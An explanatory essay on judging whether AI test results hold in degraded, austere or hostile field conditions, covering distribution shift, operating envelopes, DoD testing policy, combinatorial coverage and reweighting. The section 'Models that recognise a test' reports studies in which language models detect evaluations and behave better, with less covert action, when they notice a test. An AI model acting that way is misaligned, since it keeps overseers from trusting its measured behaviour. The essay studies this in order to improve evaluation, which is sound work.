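# Judging whether AI test results still apply in degraded, austere or hostile field conditions

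## Why a good test result can fail to hold in the field

Developers test an AI system under one set of conditions, and other people use it under another. *Test conditions* are everything that held while the testers gathered their evidence: place, weather, equipment, data, people and software version. *Field conditions* are those in which the system will have to work. They may be degraded (the network keeps dropping, some of the data never arrive), austere (little power, no spare parts, no specialist within a day's drive) or hostile (someone wants the system to fail). A test result *transfers* when it remains a sound guide to performance under field conditions. Evaluators have to judge whether it will, usually before anyone has used the system in the field.

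In 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental program that had learned to find a single missile seen from an oblique angle. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that its performance collapsed when it had to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. Military Times puts its accuracy at roughly 25 per cent, although the program's confidence in its answers was 90 per cent. The failure was lucky because it came to light in a test and not in combat, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. If the Air Force had tested the program only on oblique images, the result would have been good and the weakness would have gone unnoticed.

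With most machinery, engineers can use physics to infer from a test how it will perform in the field. A bridge that holds forty tonnes, for example, will hold thirty. There is much less basis for such inferences in machine learning, where a model learns a procedure from many examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that it is hard to generalise from particular tests of these systems, for several reasons: small changes in the input can change the output, the behaviour depends in complicated ways on the training data, a vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters with no straightforward meaning that a tester could inspect, and developers keep changing the configuration. The guidebook does not extend this warning to systems that only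 follow human-written rules, which it treats as ordinary software for testing purposes.

### Evidence, argument and claim

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) uses the *assurance case*, an older idea from safety engineering, to set out what is needed before a test result can justify a decision to rely on a system. An assurance case has three parts. The claim states what must be true for the system to be acceptable in its intended use. The evidence is what people have observed of the system. The argument explains why evidence gathered in one place supports a claim about another.

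In an invented example, a search-and-rescue service wants to equip its drones with a detector that marks people in aerial images. The service claims that the detector will mark most of the people the camera can see on a foggy day, but its evidence is a tally of people marked and missed on clear days. It might argue that the detector should work in fog because a person at a given height fills as many pixels in fog as in sunshine, fog lowers the contrast by a known amount, and the detector still worked when testers lowered the contrast of the clear images by that amount. A sceptic can challenge these steps only once the argument is written down. One objection is that fog also blurs edges and lowers contrast more at greater distances, so an evenly faded image may be a poor substitute for a foggy one, though this may not defeat the argument.

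Richard and colleagues worry most about cases where the claim and the evidence are both in order but the argument connecting them is missing. Such a file looks complete because the testers met every process requirement and the numbers are accurate, even though no one has examined whether the results would hold in the field.

### The four matches

A test examines a particular test article under particular conditions, at a sample of points and with a chosen set of measures. Richard and colleagues hold that the results support a claim about the fielded system only as far as the article, conditions, points and measures each correspond to real operations.

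The *test article* is the thing that the testers actually had in front of them. Suppose they ran the detector on a large office computer, and the drone carries a compressed version that fits on a small processor. The two share a name and perhaps a version number, but the test result belongs to the first. An AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools and memory of its own, can drift away from the tested article with no declared update, since its memory fills up as people use it. (This is one source of strain on the eight assumptions that Richard and colleagues find beneath established test methods.)

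Most people think first of a mismatch in *conditions*. Suppose a system was tested in clear daylight with a strong radio link, then used for a search at dusk, in fog, behind a ridge. Evaluators record the range of conditions that a performance claim covers in an operating envelope, and the test results don't show how well the system will perform in a search outside that range.

The *sampled points* are the individual cases that the testers chose from within those conditions. A mismatch here is easier to overlook because the test and the search can both fit the description "forest, daylight, no wind" while their cases differ. For example, the test team may have asked volunteers to lie down where it was convenient, in clearings and beside tracks, whereas lost walkers tend to turn up under trees.

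The *measures* may differ. The testers may have counted the share of people whom the detector marked in at least one image, while the rescue service wants to know how many people its teams reach in time. A detector that marks everyone but also marks two hundred boulders an hour will do well on the testers' measure and still send teams up the wrong slopes.

Road data illustrate the last mismatch. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their *disengagements*, when the automated driving stopped and a person took over. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that these counts cannot rank the companies by safety. A disengagement is not a measure of safe driving, and the companies chose their own vehicles, routes and surroundings, so the rate reflects those choices as well as the software. The federal road-safety agency,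 NHTSA, instead collects crash reports, which are closer to what people care about. But those reports lack a denominator, such as distance driven, and a company that drives ten times as far has ten times the opportunity to crash. Several reports may also describe the same crash. All these records come from real vehicles on real roads, so evidence does not transfer merely because it came from the field.

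No test matches the field in every respect, and none needs to. The colour of the drone's casing, for example, probably has no effect on the detector. Some differences strengthen the claim. If testers flew in thicker fog than the crews will ever face, a good result is more reassuring, though conditions that are harder for a human eye are not always harder for a learned model. Anyone claiming that the result holds in the field has to address the differences that could plausibly lower performance, and someone who knows both the system and the field has to decide which those are.

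### How the inputs and answers can shift

Statisticians have an exact vocabulary for mismatches in the conditions and the sampled points. Write $x$ for an input, such as one image, and $y$ for the correct answer, such as "person" or "no person". Pairs $(x, y)$ turn up in the tests with probabilities $P_{\text{test}}(x, y)$ and in the field with probabilities $P_{\text{field}}(x, y)$. *Distribution shift* means that the two differ. Either distribution splits into factors in two ways:

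$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

The usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

In *covariate shift* the inputs change, so that $P_{\text{test}}(x) \neq P_{\text{field}}(x)$, while $P(y \mid x)$ stays as it was. Fog rolls in and the images turn grey, but an image that shows a person still shows a person. Let $a(x)$ be the chance that the model answers correctly on input $x$. Its accuracy in the tests is then an average over the test inputs,

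$$A_{\text{test}} = \sum_x P_{\text{test}}(x)\,a(x),$$

and its accuracy in the field is the same sum with $P_{\text{field}}(x)$ as the weights. If the tests included a fair number of foggy images, an evaluator can give those images more weight and get a usable estimate. If they included none, there is nothing to reweight: $a(x)$ in fog is simply unknown, however many thousand clear images the testers used.

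*Label shift* is a change in how often each outcome occurs, $P(y)$, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Suppose a hypothetical program that reads chest X-rays catches 90 per cent of pneumonias and wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy patients. On a hospital ward where 200 in every 1,000 patients have pneumonia, it flags 180 of them and 40 healthy patients, so about four flags in five are right. At a screening clinic where only 20 in every 1,000 have pneumonia, it flags 18 of them and 49 healthy patients, so only about one flag in four is right. The program distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones as well as before, but a doctor who learned on the ward to trust its flags would be wrong about most of the patients it flags at the clinic.

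The correct answer for the same input can also change, which is called *concept shift*, a change in $P(y \mid x)$. Suppose the rescue service uses its detector to flag people who may need help. On the test flights, every figure on the hillside was a volunteer playing a casualty. During a real search, the service's own ground teams are also on the hillside. A figure in a bright jacket is now more likely to be a rescuer, so an image that the detector was right to flag in testing may no longer warrant a flag.

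These distinctions matter because some shifts are easier to notice than others. An evaluator may be able to detect covariate shift by comparing field images with test images, without knowing the correct answers. Label shift often changes how frequently the system raises a flag. Concept shift can leave both the images and the flags unchanged, in which case someone has to go and check what was actually on the hillside.

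Real changes usually combine several kinds of shift. The Air Force program faced a new viewing angle, which is covariate shift, and also several missiles instead of one, which changed what there was to find. Patients at a screening clinic probably have milder pneumonia than patients on a ward, so their X-rays differ too, and the calculation above overstates the program's performance. These terms also don't cover a mismatch in the article or the measures, such as a slower processor that ruins a result on the same images.

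### Testing the model, the system and the crew

How much an argument has to carry also depends on what the testers put to the test.

A *model test* runs the trained model alone, normally on a set of images that people have already labelled with the right answers. It is cheap and repeatable, so testers can run fifty thousand images overnight, break the results down by light and terrain, and compare successive versions of the model on the same images. But they do not learn what happens when the camera shakes in the wind or the processor slows down in the heat, or whether a person looking at the screen will notice what the model marks.

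In a test of the *integrated system*, the drone flies with its own camera, processor, radio link and display. This reveals faults in how the parts work together, such as images that arrive too late or a video link that discards fine detail the model needs. But if the manufacturer's engineers operate it, the result shows what the equipment can do when used by the people who know it best. A volunteer crew using it at four in the morning may get worse results.

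An *operational test* has typical users operate the whole system in conditions as close to real use as the testers can arrange. It is the only one of these tests that measures the outcome the buyer wants, such as people found per search. Richard and colleagues add that a new AI system can change who decides what and who knows what, so a team may perform differently even if the technology behaves exactly as before. Only a test that includes the team can detect that. But operational tests are slow and expensive, so there are few of them. A dozen searches will not include every combination of weather and terrain, and if a search fails, it may be hard to tell whether the model, the link or the crew was at fault. Rare events are almost impossible to measure this way. Lin and colleagues cite work which found that showing a difference in severe road accidents takes hundreds of millions of miles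 of driving.

So evaluators need all of these tests, but the order is less simple than it used to be. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of the US Air Force's practice, describes the traditional sequence for aircraft. Developmental tests check parts and their integration against technical specifications. Operational tests then check whether representative personnel can accomplish the mission with the aircraft, and an aircraft that fails goes back to development. According to the study, this clean division worked well for some seventy years but fails for AI. The study considers it certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data, and it calls for testing and retraining to continue after the system enters service.

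### Who makes the judgement

In the armed forces, test agencies gather and evaluate the data, but an authority outside the test organisation usually decides whether to field the system. Richard and colleagues separate *testing*, which generates data under stated conditions, from *evaluation*, which judges the data against stated criteria, and both from the *determination* to field. The authority that makes the determination also weighs operational need, cost and schedule. It may reasonably field a system on thin evidence because the alternative is worse, but it should not then describe the evidence as strong.

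Regulators face a different difficulty because the company they regulate often holds the best data. Lin and colleagues give the example of Waymo, the driverless-taxi operator. A study with access to Waymo's mileage compared crashes over 7.14 million miles without a human driver against benchmarks for human drivers. Public crash reports alone would not have been enough to make that comparison. Waymo also has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues do not dismiss such studies for that reason, but they ask for open methods and, where feasible, independent replication.

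A medical regulator may clear a diagnostic program on evidence from a few clinics. Each hospital that installs it has its own scanners, patients and habits of ordering scans, so the program may perform worse there despite being cleared. A sensible hospital would test it on some of its own past cases before any doctor relies on it.

Purchasers may have to judge between conflicting accounts. In January 2026 *Bloomberg* reported that Ukraine had suspended further orders of the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing, after front-line tests. Citing a German defence ministry presentation and unnamed sources, it said that only a quarter of the drones had launched successfully, that jamming had repeatedly cut the link to the operators, and that some of the promised AI tools were missing. Three of the sources connected the launch failures with a mechanical fault in the catapult, which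 no test of the AI model would have revealed. Helsing (2026) replied that the tests had succeeded and that the unit which ran them had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones. In October Rozouvan (2026), in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, reported rising demand among Ukrainian units, but this does not show how often the drones hit their targets. Kyiv Post quotes the company as confident that test performance "will translate well into high hit rates on the battlefield", even under electronic warfare. To assess that claim, a buyer would want to know which version flew, how heavy the jamming was, which targets and launch sites the testers chose, and whether failed launches counted as misses.

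## Comparing the test record with the field conditions

Helsing's prediction of high hit rates on the battlefield is too vague for a buyer to check. To judge whether a test result applies in the field, an evaluator first states what the system has to do, precisely enough that a test could prove the statement false. The evaluator can then compare the field conditions with the *test record*, meaning the results and whatever the testers recorded about how they got them.

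### Writing a claim that can be checked

Vague claims are common. In a guidebook on testing autonomous systems, DAU (2026), the US military's university for acquisition staff, says that some requirements are too broad or poorly defined for any test to show whether they have been met, while others are too narrow or depend on somebody's opinion.

An accuracy figure can omit most of the details needed to compare a test with field conditions. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an August 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, gives accuracy figures for Maven, a US military program that finds objects in images and video. In 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts in the same evaluations. A commander cannot tell from those figures alone whether the images showed desert or snow, how many images there were, or what counted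 as correct.

A checkable claim states a task, a measure, a threshold, a level of confidence and the conditions. The rescue service from the earlier example might write:

> On searches flown by volunteer crews, the compressed detector on the drone marks at least 80 per cent of the people visible to the camera, with 95 per cent confidence. This applies by day, at dusk or at night, in clear air, fog or smoke, and whether the radio link is working or lost.

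The detector's task is to mark people in the drone's images, and the measure is the share of visible people it marks in at least one image. That measure ignores false marks, so the service needs a second claim that limits them. When the radio link drops, the drone may keep marking people, but the crew will not hear about them until it lands. If that delay matters, the service also needs a claim about how soon a mark reaches the crew.

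The 95 per cent means that the testers' method would wrongly pass a detector with a true rate of 80 per cent or lower at most one time in twenty. With 100 independent trials, the detector would have to mark at least 87 people to pass, because a detector with a true rate of exactly 80 per cent would mark that many by luck slightly less than one time in twenty. A hundred images of the same volunteer in the same clearing do not count as 100 independent trials.

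The service also has to decide whether the 80 per cent applies to its searches on average or to each condition it has listed. Suppose a detector marked 90 per cent of visible people by day and 40 per cent at night, and one visible person in ten was out at night. It would pass with an average of 85 per cent, but nobody should rely on it for a night search. A claim about every condition needs evidence from each one. For a claim about the average, the evaluator also needs an *operational profile*, an estimate of how often each condition will occur, to reweight the old results.

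A clear claim may still be impractical to test. The Department of Defense wants its testers to ask whether they could build a workable test programme for a requirement, as well as whether it is testable in principle. If the service demanded a rate of 99.99 per cent with the same confidence, the testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a miss.

When evidence is thin, a supplier may be tempted to keep the number and drop some of the conditions. Lin and colleagues argue that the conditions are part of the claim, not a qualification added afterwards. If the service deletes "smoke", it has made a new claim. That may be sensible, as long as the crews learn that the claim no longer covers smoke.

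### Listing the field conditions under seven heads

An evaluator who lists field conditions from memory will probably include the weather but overlook less obvious conditions, such as the state of the batteries. Working through seven categories helps: physical environment, sensors, communications, data, people, supporting systems and opponent. Suppose the rescue service originally tested on clear days and has now added some flights at dusk and in daytime fog. Its comparison might begin like this.

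| Head | Test record | Field conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Physical environment | Day and dusk in clear air, fog by day; one open valley in summer | Any hour; clear air, fog or wildfire smoke; forest, scree and snow |
| Sensors | New camera with a clean lens | Older cameras, rain or dust on the lens |
| Communications | Working radio link on every flight | Link drops behind ridges |
| Data | Volunteers lying in clearings; every image reached the detector | People partly hidden under trees, rescuers also in view; some images arrive late or never |
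| People | Rested engineers from the manufacturer | Volunteer crews, sometimes at four in the morning |
| Supporting systems | Full batteries, good satellite positioning, current maps | Cold batteries, poor positioning in gorges, old maps |
| Opponent | None | None expected |

Rescuers, maintenance staff and weather records are better sources for the right-hand column than the developer. The middle column has to come from the test record, and the evaluator should not fill gaps with what seems likely. If nobody noted whether the lens was wet, the entry should be "unknown" rather than "clean".

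For each difference, the evaluator then asks how it could plausibly lower performance. Smoke scatters light and hides the outline of a body. A cold battery might make the drone fly home before it has covered the slope, so that the search misses a casualty even though the detector is as accurate as before. If positioning is poor, the detector may mark a person correctly but the crew may still send the ground team to the wrong gully.

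The entry under "opponent" is also an assumption. A lost walker wants the drone to see them, but a person hiding from the police doesn't, so the entry has to change if the police borrow the drones.

The heads also interact. A wildfire brings smoke, may knock out a radio mast and keeps crews awake for two nights, so three rows of the table can worsen during the same search. Military buyers have started to look for tests that span several heads. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a call from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, for software that could simulate operational stress and failing networks under controlled, repeatable conditions and run automated attacks on a model. The unit also wanted to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Such a tool can combine smoke and a dead link in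 one trial, but the evaluator would still have to show that the simulated stress resembles the real thing.

### Two ways of stating an envelope

The evaluator uses this list to write the operating envelope. Engineers in automated driving and radar target recognition have settled on quite different methods for this.

In driving, the envelope is called the *operational design domain*, or ODD. The engineering body SAE International defines it in its standard J3016 as the conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function, which may include limits on weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road type. A driverless taxi's ODD might be the streets in one mapped district with speed limits up to 60 kilometres an hour, by day or night, in anything up to moderate rain.

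An ODD describes what the designers intend. A company can include "moderate rain" before its cars have ever driven in rain, so an evaluator has to compare the ODD with the test record line by line. A sensor or a person also has to be able to recognise the ODD's boundaries during operation. "Moderate rain" needs a figure in millimetres an hour and a way to measure it, and the vehicle needs a fallback, such as pulling over, for heavier rain. Similarly, if the rescue service's claim covers fog with visibility down to 200 metres, a crew needs a way to judge that distance on a dark hillside.

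The ODD also limits how far others may generalise a safety record. A low crash rate in a sunny city with wide streets is evidence of safety only in that city.

Radar researchers defined their conditions by how far the test images differ from the training images. Their standard example is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a US military research programme of the 1990s. It used synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes received along a flight path into one detailed image. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) describes the public data as images of ten types of vehicle, including tanks, personnel carriers and a bulldozer, taken from every side at a resolution of one foot.

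Under *standard operating conditions*, the test set contains the same vehicles in the same configurations as the training set, seen from somewhat different angles. Under *extended operating conditions*, the test set differs substantially from the training set, for example in the version of the tank, the position of its moving parts or the *depression angle*, which is how steeply the radar points down. Researchers typically train a model on images taken at 17 degrees, then test it at 15 degrees for the standard condition and at 30 or 45 degrees for an extended one.

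These changes have physical effects. According to *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023), a large depression angle can alter a vehicle's radar signature and strengthen the clutter around it. The paper sorts extended conditions into those of the sensor (angle and noise), the target (configuration and version) and the environment (scene and partial concealment). These categories cover the first rows of the table above fairly well. Some models remain accurate under some of these changes. In *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), a network trained at a depression angle of 17 degrees recognised more than 94 per cent of targets at 30 degrees, and 98.36 per cent when the vehicles' configuration changed.

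This approach helps testers separate causes. If a model does well at 15 degrees and badly at 45, with the same vehicles and the same radar, the change in angle is the likely cause. But "standard" conditions are those that resemble the training images, which may not resemble a war, so a model could pass every extended condition without being tested on a tank under a camouflage net in a town. The definitions have also changed over the years. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, found so many variants of both kinds of condition that readers could not directly compare the published algorithms. Researchers still use the data. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), for example, reports tests at up to 45 degrees.

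For the rescue service, an ODD would record that searches happen at night and in smoke. An MSTAR-style comparison would add how much images taken in those conditions differ from anything in the detector's training set. The service needs both because the training set may contain nothing like the conditions its crews routinely face.

### When an opponent chooses the conditions

A hostile setting is hard to capture in any list of conditions because an opponent, unlike fog, responds to the system being used. Suppose an army publishes an envelope in which its drones work in rain, at dusk and against a jammer of a certain power. An opponent who learns of it will buy a stronger jammer.

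The frequency of each condition is also hard to estimate when an opponent can influence it. Planners can use decades of weather records to work out how often fog fills a valley in November, but they have no equivalent records for predicting an opponent's actions, which depend partly on what has worked before. The system's average performance across the listed conditions is therefore a poor guide, because the opponent will try to create the condition in which the system does worst. Some relevant conditions, such as a new kind of decoy, may not exist when the testers write the list.

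An evaluator can still list what the opponent is able to do: how strong a signal they can transmit and from what distance, whether they can obtain a captured drone, and whether they can slip images into the training data. Capabilities usually change more slowly than tactics. The claim then applies "against an opponent with these means, as of this date", which is weaker than a claim about the weather, but a test could still contradict it.

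### What the US Department of Defense requires

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has made part of this comparison policy. Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024), effective from 9 December 2024, sets out how DoD organisations must run operational and *live-fire tests* of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire tests examine whether a system survives attack and whether its weapons work.

Much of the manual concerns data. Developers train a model on one set of examples and tune it on a second, the validation set, drawn from the same population. They share a third set with the testers so that both sides measure the model in the same way. DoD also requires an independent test set, which has no items in common with the other three and which the testers keep from the developers. A developer who has seen the test images can adjust the model to suit them, perhaps without meaning to, and a high score is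 then poor evidence of how the model will perform on new images. If the rescue service sends the manufacturer its hidden images so that an engineer can investigate a miss, the service will need new ones to test the next version.

Test data can be withheld and still differ from field conditions, for example if every image was taken on a clear day. DoD therefore also wants the independent set to be representative of operations, to include *out-of-distribution* samples (examples unlike those in the training data), and to allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. The images may be real, synthetic or both, and the set should grow more comprehensive over time. DoD also tells evaluators to consider whether compressing a model or converting it for different hardware has affected it, a concern the rescue service has about its small on-board processor.

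The manual gives two example measures of whether a test set is adequate. The first compares the test set with the training set and treats a less similar test set as more diverse. The second compares the test set with the operational environment by checking which combinations of features are present or absent. An evaluator who used only the first could be badly misled. For example, pictures of a crowded beach are very different from the detector's training images but would be useless for judging a mountain search. DoD leaves each programme to decide how close the match must be.

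For hostile settings, DoD requires live-fire testers to include data poisoning (tampering with the data behind a model), evasion (deceiving the model in use), and attempts to extract information from the system in their tests. Test plans must also identify which results will need rechecking as sensors, data and threats change.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. It does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own choices, or generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. DoD intends to add both when test procedures for them mature. The manual would therefore cover the person detector but not a language model that drafted the search plan. The department's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing also leaves generative AI to a later edition.

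DoD does not appear to have amended the manual since. On 11 July 2026, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the department's newer name, the Department of War, still showed the original date and no change number. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* recorded no change to the parent instruction, 5000.98, by June. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted that as of March 2026 officials planned to revise policies on testing weapon systems by the end of the year, but it is unclear whether the revisions will include this manual.

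Systems that the manual does not cover are already entering military use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 report on the department, includes agentic AI among the military uses it covers. According to a War on the Rocks commentary, the department's strategy calls for adopting the newest models within 30 days of their release. The commentary also says that the operational test office lost roughly half its staff in 2025 and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models. Its account may be slanted because it argues for more testing capacity, but it is consistent with the manual's exclusion of these systems.

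### Models that recognise a test

With generative models, the test can also differ from the field in a way that none of the seven heads covers. A language model's instructions may contain clues that it is being tested, such as an invented company, an oddly tidy problem or a folder named "eval". If the model behaves better when it detects such clues, its good behaviour may not transfer to the field.

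There is evidence that models can recognise tests and that this sometimes changes what they do. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance, though not as well as people could. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), models acted covertly less often when researchers altered their written reasoning to make awareness of a test more prominent. Making it less prominent had the opposite effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it has since become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

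An evaluator can reduce the clues by replaying real cases, and can run the same task with and without the clues to see whether behaviour changes. An image detector does not reason about its situation in this way, but it may have learned to rely on a quirk of the test flights, such as the volunteers' matching orange jackets. The test result would then mislead the service just as badly.

### Counting the missing combinations

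For a system like the detector, an evaluator can measure part of the gap between tests and field. *Combinatorial coverage* measures the gap in combinations of conditions, so it is one way to carry out DoD's check on which combinations are present.

The idea comes from software testing. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains that most software failures result from the interaction of only a few parameters, so testers can catch many of them by trying every pair of values rather than every full combination. Researchers apply this to machine learning by treating the features of the data as program parameters.

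*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives the definition. Let $U^t$ be the set of all valid combinations of $t$ values, each from a different factor, and let $D^t$ be those that appear in the data set $D$. The coverage of $D$ is

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}.$$

"Valid" excludes combinations that cannot occur.

The rescue service chooses three factors from its table: light (day, dusk, night), air (clear, fog, smoke) and link (working, lost). All 18 full combinations can occur. Between them they contain 9 pairs of light and air, 6 of light and link, and 6 of air and link, 21 in total. The service has flown in three combinations, day-clear, dusk-clear and day-fog, always with a working link.

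| Factors | Pairs in the tests | Missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Light and air | day-clear, dusk-clear, day-fog | day-smoke, dusk-fog, dusk-smoke, night-clear, night-fog, night-smoke |
| Light and link | day-working, dusk-working | day-lost, dusk-lost, night-working, night-lost |
| Air and link | clear-working, fog-working | clear-lost, fog-lost, smoke-working, smoke-lost |

The tests contain 7 of the 21 pairs, so $CC^2 = 7/21$, or one third, and 14 pairs are missing. The figure depends heavily on the choice of $t$. The service has covered 5 of the 8 single values ($t = 1$), missing only night, smoke and the lost link, but only 3 of the 18 full combinations ($t = 3$). A supplier could therefore report 63 per cent coverage and a critic 17 per cent from the same three sets of flights.

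Coverage in this sense compares the tests with everything that could happen. The service may care more about what does happen in a particular place, and *set-difference coverage* compares two data sets directly. Write $F^t$ for the combinations that occur in the field and $T^t$ for those in the tests. Then

$$SDCC^t(F, T) = 1 - \frac{|F^t \cap T^t|}{|F^t|}.$$

The fraction is the share of the field's combinations that the tests also contain, so the result is the share missing from the tests. A result of 0 means the tests contain every combination met in the field, and 1 means they contain none, so a high number is bad.

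Suppose the log for one valley shows searches in only four combinations, which are day-clear-working, dusk-clear-working, dusk-fog-working and night-clear-lost. They contain 10 different pairs. The tests include 6 of these and lack dusk-fog, night-clear, night-lost and clear-lost, so $SDCC^2 = 4/10 = 0.4$. The valley had no smoke, so the service's lack of testing in smoke does not affect the result. That is reasonable for last year's searches but a mistake if the forest is drier this year. The order of the two sets also matters, because reversing them gives the share of tested pairs that never occurred in the valley. That share is 1 in 7 (day-fog), and a low value would not show that the night searches were untested.

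Neither number measures how well the detector performed. It could have missed half the volunteers in daytime fog, and day-fog would still count as covered. A pair also counts as covered whether the test set has one image of it or a thousand. The evaluator chooses the factors and how to divide them, so here thin mist and dense fog share a label, and snow on the ground is left out. The factors people list may not be the ones that cause a model's errors. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) reports that coverage predicted a classifier's errors better when combined with metric learning, a technique that learns from data which examples count as similar.

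Testing every pair would also leave gaps. Nine well-chosen combinations could cover all 21 pairs, but the other nine combinations, perhaps including night, smoke and a lost link together, would remain untested. Software testers accept this because failures that need three particular values at once are relatively rare in ordinary programs. It is less certain that such failures are rare for a model detecting faint shapes in the dark.

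The 14 missing pairs also differ in importance. Night-clear may occur every week and smoke-lost only once in several years, though perhaps on the day when the most people need to be found. Coverage weights them equally, so before the service decides which gaps to close, it needs its operational profile and some idea of how much harm a miss would do.

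## Calculating what the old results imply for the field

An operational profile also lets the rescue service recalculate the results it already has. The testers flew mostly on clear days, so the detector's overall score mainly reflects its performance in clear weather. If they kept separate tallies for each condition, the service can calculate the score for a different mix of weather without flying again.

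### Reweighting by operational profile

Suppose the record holds 1,000 independent trials, each with one person visible to the camera. The last column is the service's forecast for autumn searches in a damp valley, excluding night searches, for which there are no results.

| Condition | Trials | People marked | Rate | Share of trials | Expected share in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 800 | 760 | 95% | 80% | 30% |
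| Dusk | 150 | 120 | 80% | 15% | 30% |
| Fog | 50 | 30 | 60% | 5% | 40% |

The detector marked 910 people out of 1,000, or 91.0 per cent. To estimate its rate in the valley, the service multiplies the rate in each condition, $\hat a_c$, by that condition's share of the field, $w_c$, and adds up the results:

$$\hat A_{\text{field}} = \sum_c w_c\,\hat a_c = 0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.40 \times 0.60 = 0.765.$$

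The estimate for the valley is therefore 76.5 per cent. It is also much less certain than the original score, because it leans heavily on only 50 foggy trials. With $n_c$ trials in condition $c$, its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_c \frac{w_c^2\,\hat a_c(1-\hat a_c)}{n_c}} \approx 0.029.$$

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 71 to 82 per cent. One trial in twenty was run in fog, but fog accounts for 88 per cent of the variance.

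Statisticians often summarise this loss of precision as an *effective sample size*, roughly the number of trials in the field's own mix that would be as informative as the reweighted record:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_c w_c^2/n_c} \approx 256.$$

The service flew 1,000 trials, but they are equivalent to only about 256. Even that figure is slightly too high, because the formula assumes every trial is equally noisy, and the detector's results vary most in fog, where there are fewest trials. The width of the interval suggests the equivalent of about 207 trials.

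The service wanted a detector that marks at least 80 per cent of visible people. The detector tested would easily meet that standard on the testers' mix of weather. On the valley's mix, the record doesn't show whether it would, because 80 per cent lies inside the interval.

The estimate depends on the forecast mix of conditions. If fog made up 20 per cent of the field and the other two conditions 40 per cent each, the estimate would rise to 82 per cent. The shares also have to be measured in the same unit as the trials, in this case people visible to the camera. Shares of flying hours would give a different mix if, say, most walkers get lost at dusk.

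### A condition that nobody tested

Now suppose that wildfire smoke makes up 20 per cent of the field and the other conditions keep their proportions within the remaining 80 per cent. Those conditions contribute $0.8 \times 0.765 = 0.612$ to the overall rate. The detector's rate in smoke could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so the overall rate lies between 61 and 81 per cent. More flights in clear air, dusk or fog would not narrow that range.

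The range accounts only for uncertainty about smoke. If the service also allows for sampling error in the other conditions, the range widens to about 57 to 86 per cent.

A plausible number for the missing rate, such as the rate in fog, would still be a guess, and the range shows how much the average depends on it. To average 80 per cent, the detector would have to mark 94 per cent of the people visible in smoke, almost as many as on a clear day.

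An evaluator can narrow the range with assumptions. If smoke is no easier for the detector than clear air, the upper end falls to about 80 per cent. If smoke is no harder than fog, the lower end rises to about 73 per cent. The first assumption seems safe enough, but the second is doubtful because smoke can be thicker than any fog in the tests. An evaluator who uses the second assumption should record it beside the result.

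### When the rate within a condition changes

Reweighting corrects for how often each condition occurs. It assumes that the detector's rate *within* each condition is the same in the field as in the tests:

$$P_{\text{field}}(\text{marked} \mid c) = P_{\text{test}}(\text{marked} \mid c).$$

This estimate can be wrong even when the weather forecast is perfect. Suppose that 40 of the foggy trials took place in thin fog, where the detector marked 28 people, and 10 in dense fog, where it marked 2. Together they give the 60 per cent in the table. If half the valley's fog is dense, the rate in fog is 45 per cent and the overall estimate drops from 76.5 to 70.5 per cent.

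The service could split fog into two conditions, but the estimate for dense fog would then rest on ten trials. Finer categories make the assumption more believable but the estimates noisier. The service can also split only by things the testers wrote down. If the volunteers in the foggy trials all lay in clearings and the valley is wooded, there are no foggy trials under trees to reweight.

### What transportability theory adds

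Whether the assumption holds depends on why the test and the field differ. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, studied this for medical and social experiments. In their example, researchers measure a treatment's effect in each age group in a Los Angeles trial and want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, they can weight each age group's result by its share of New York's population. The rescue service does the same calculation, and demographers have used versions of it for more than a century.

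Suppose instead that nobody recorded age, only how well people spoke the language, which rises with age but has no influence on the treatment. New York has more fluent speakers. If that is because its people are older, the treatment's effect there may differ. If the two cities have the same ages and New Yorkers learn the language sooner, the Los Angeles average applies unchanged, and reweighting by fluency would introduce an error. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is "a causal, not statistical notion".

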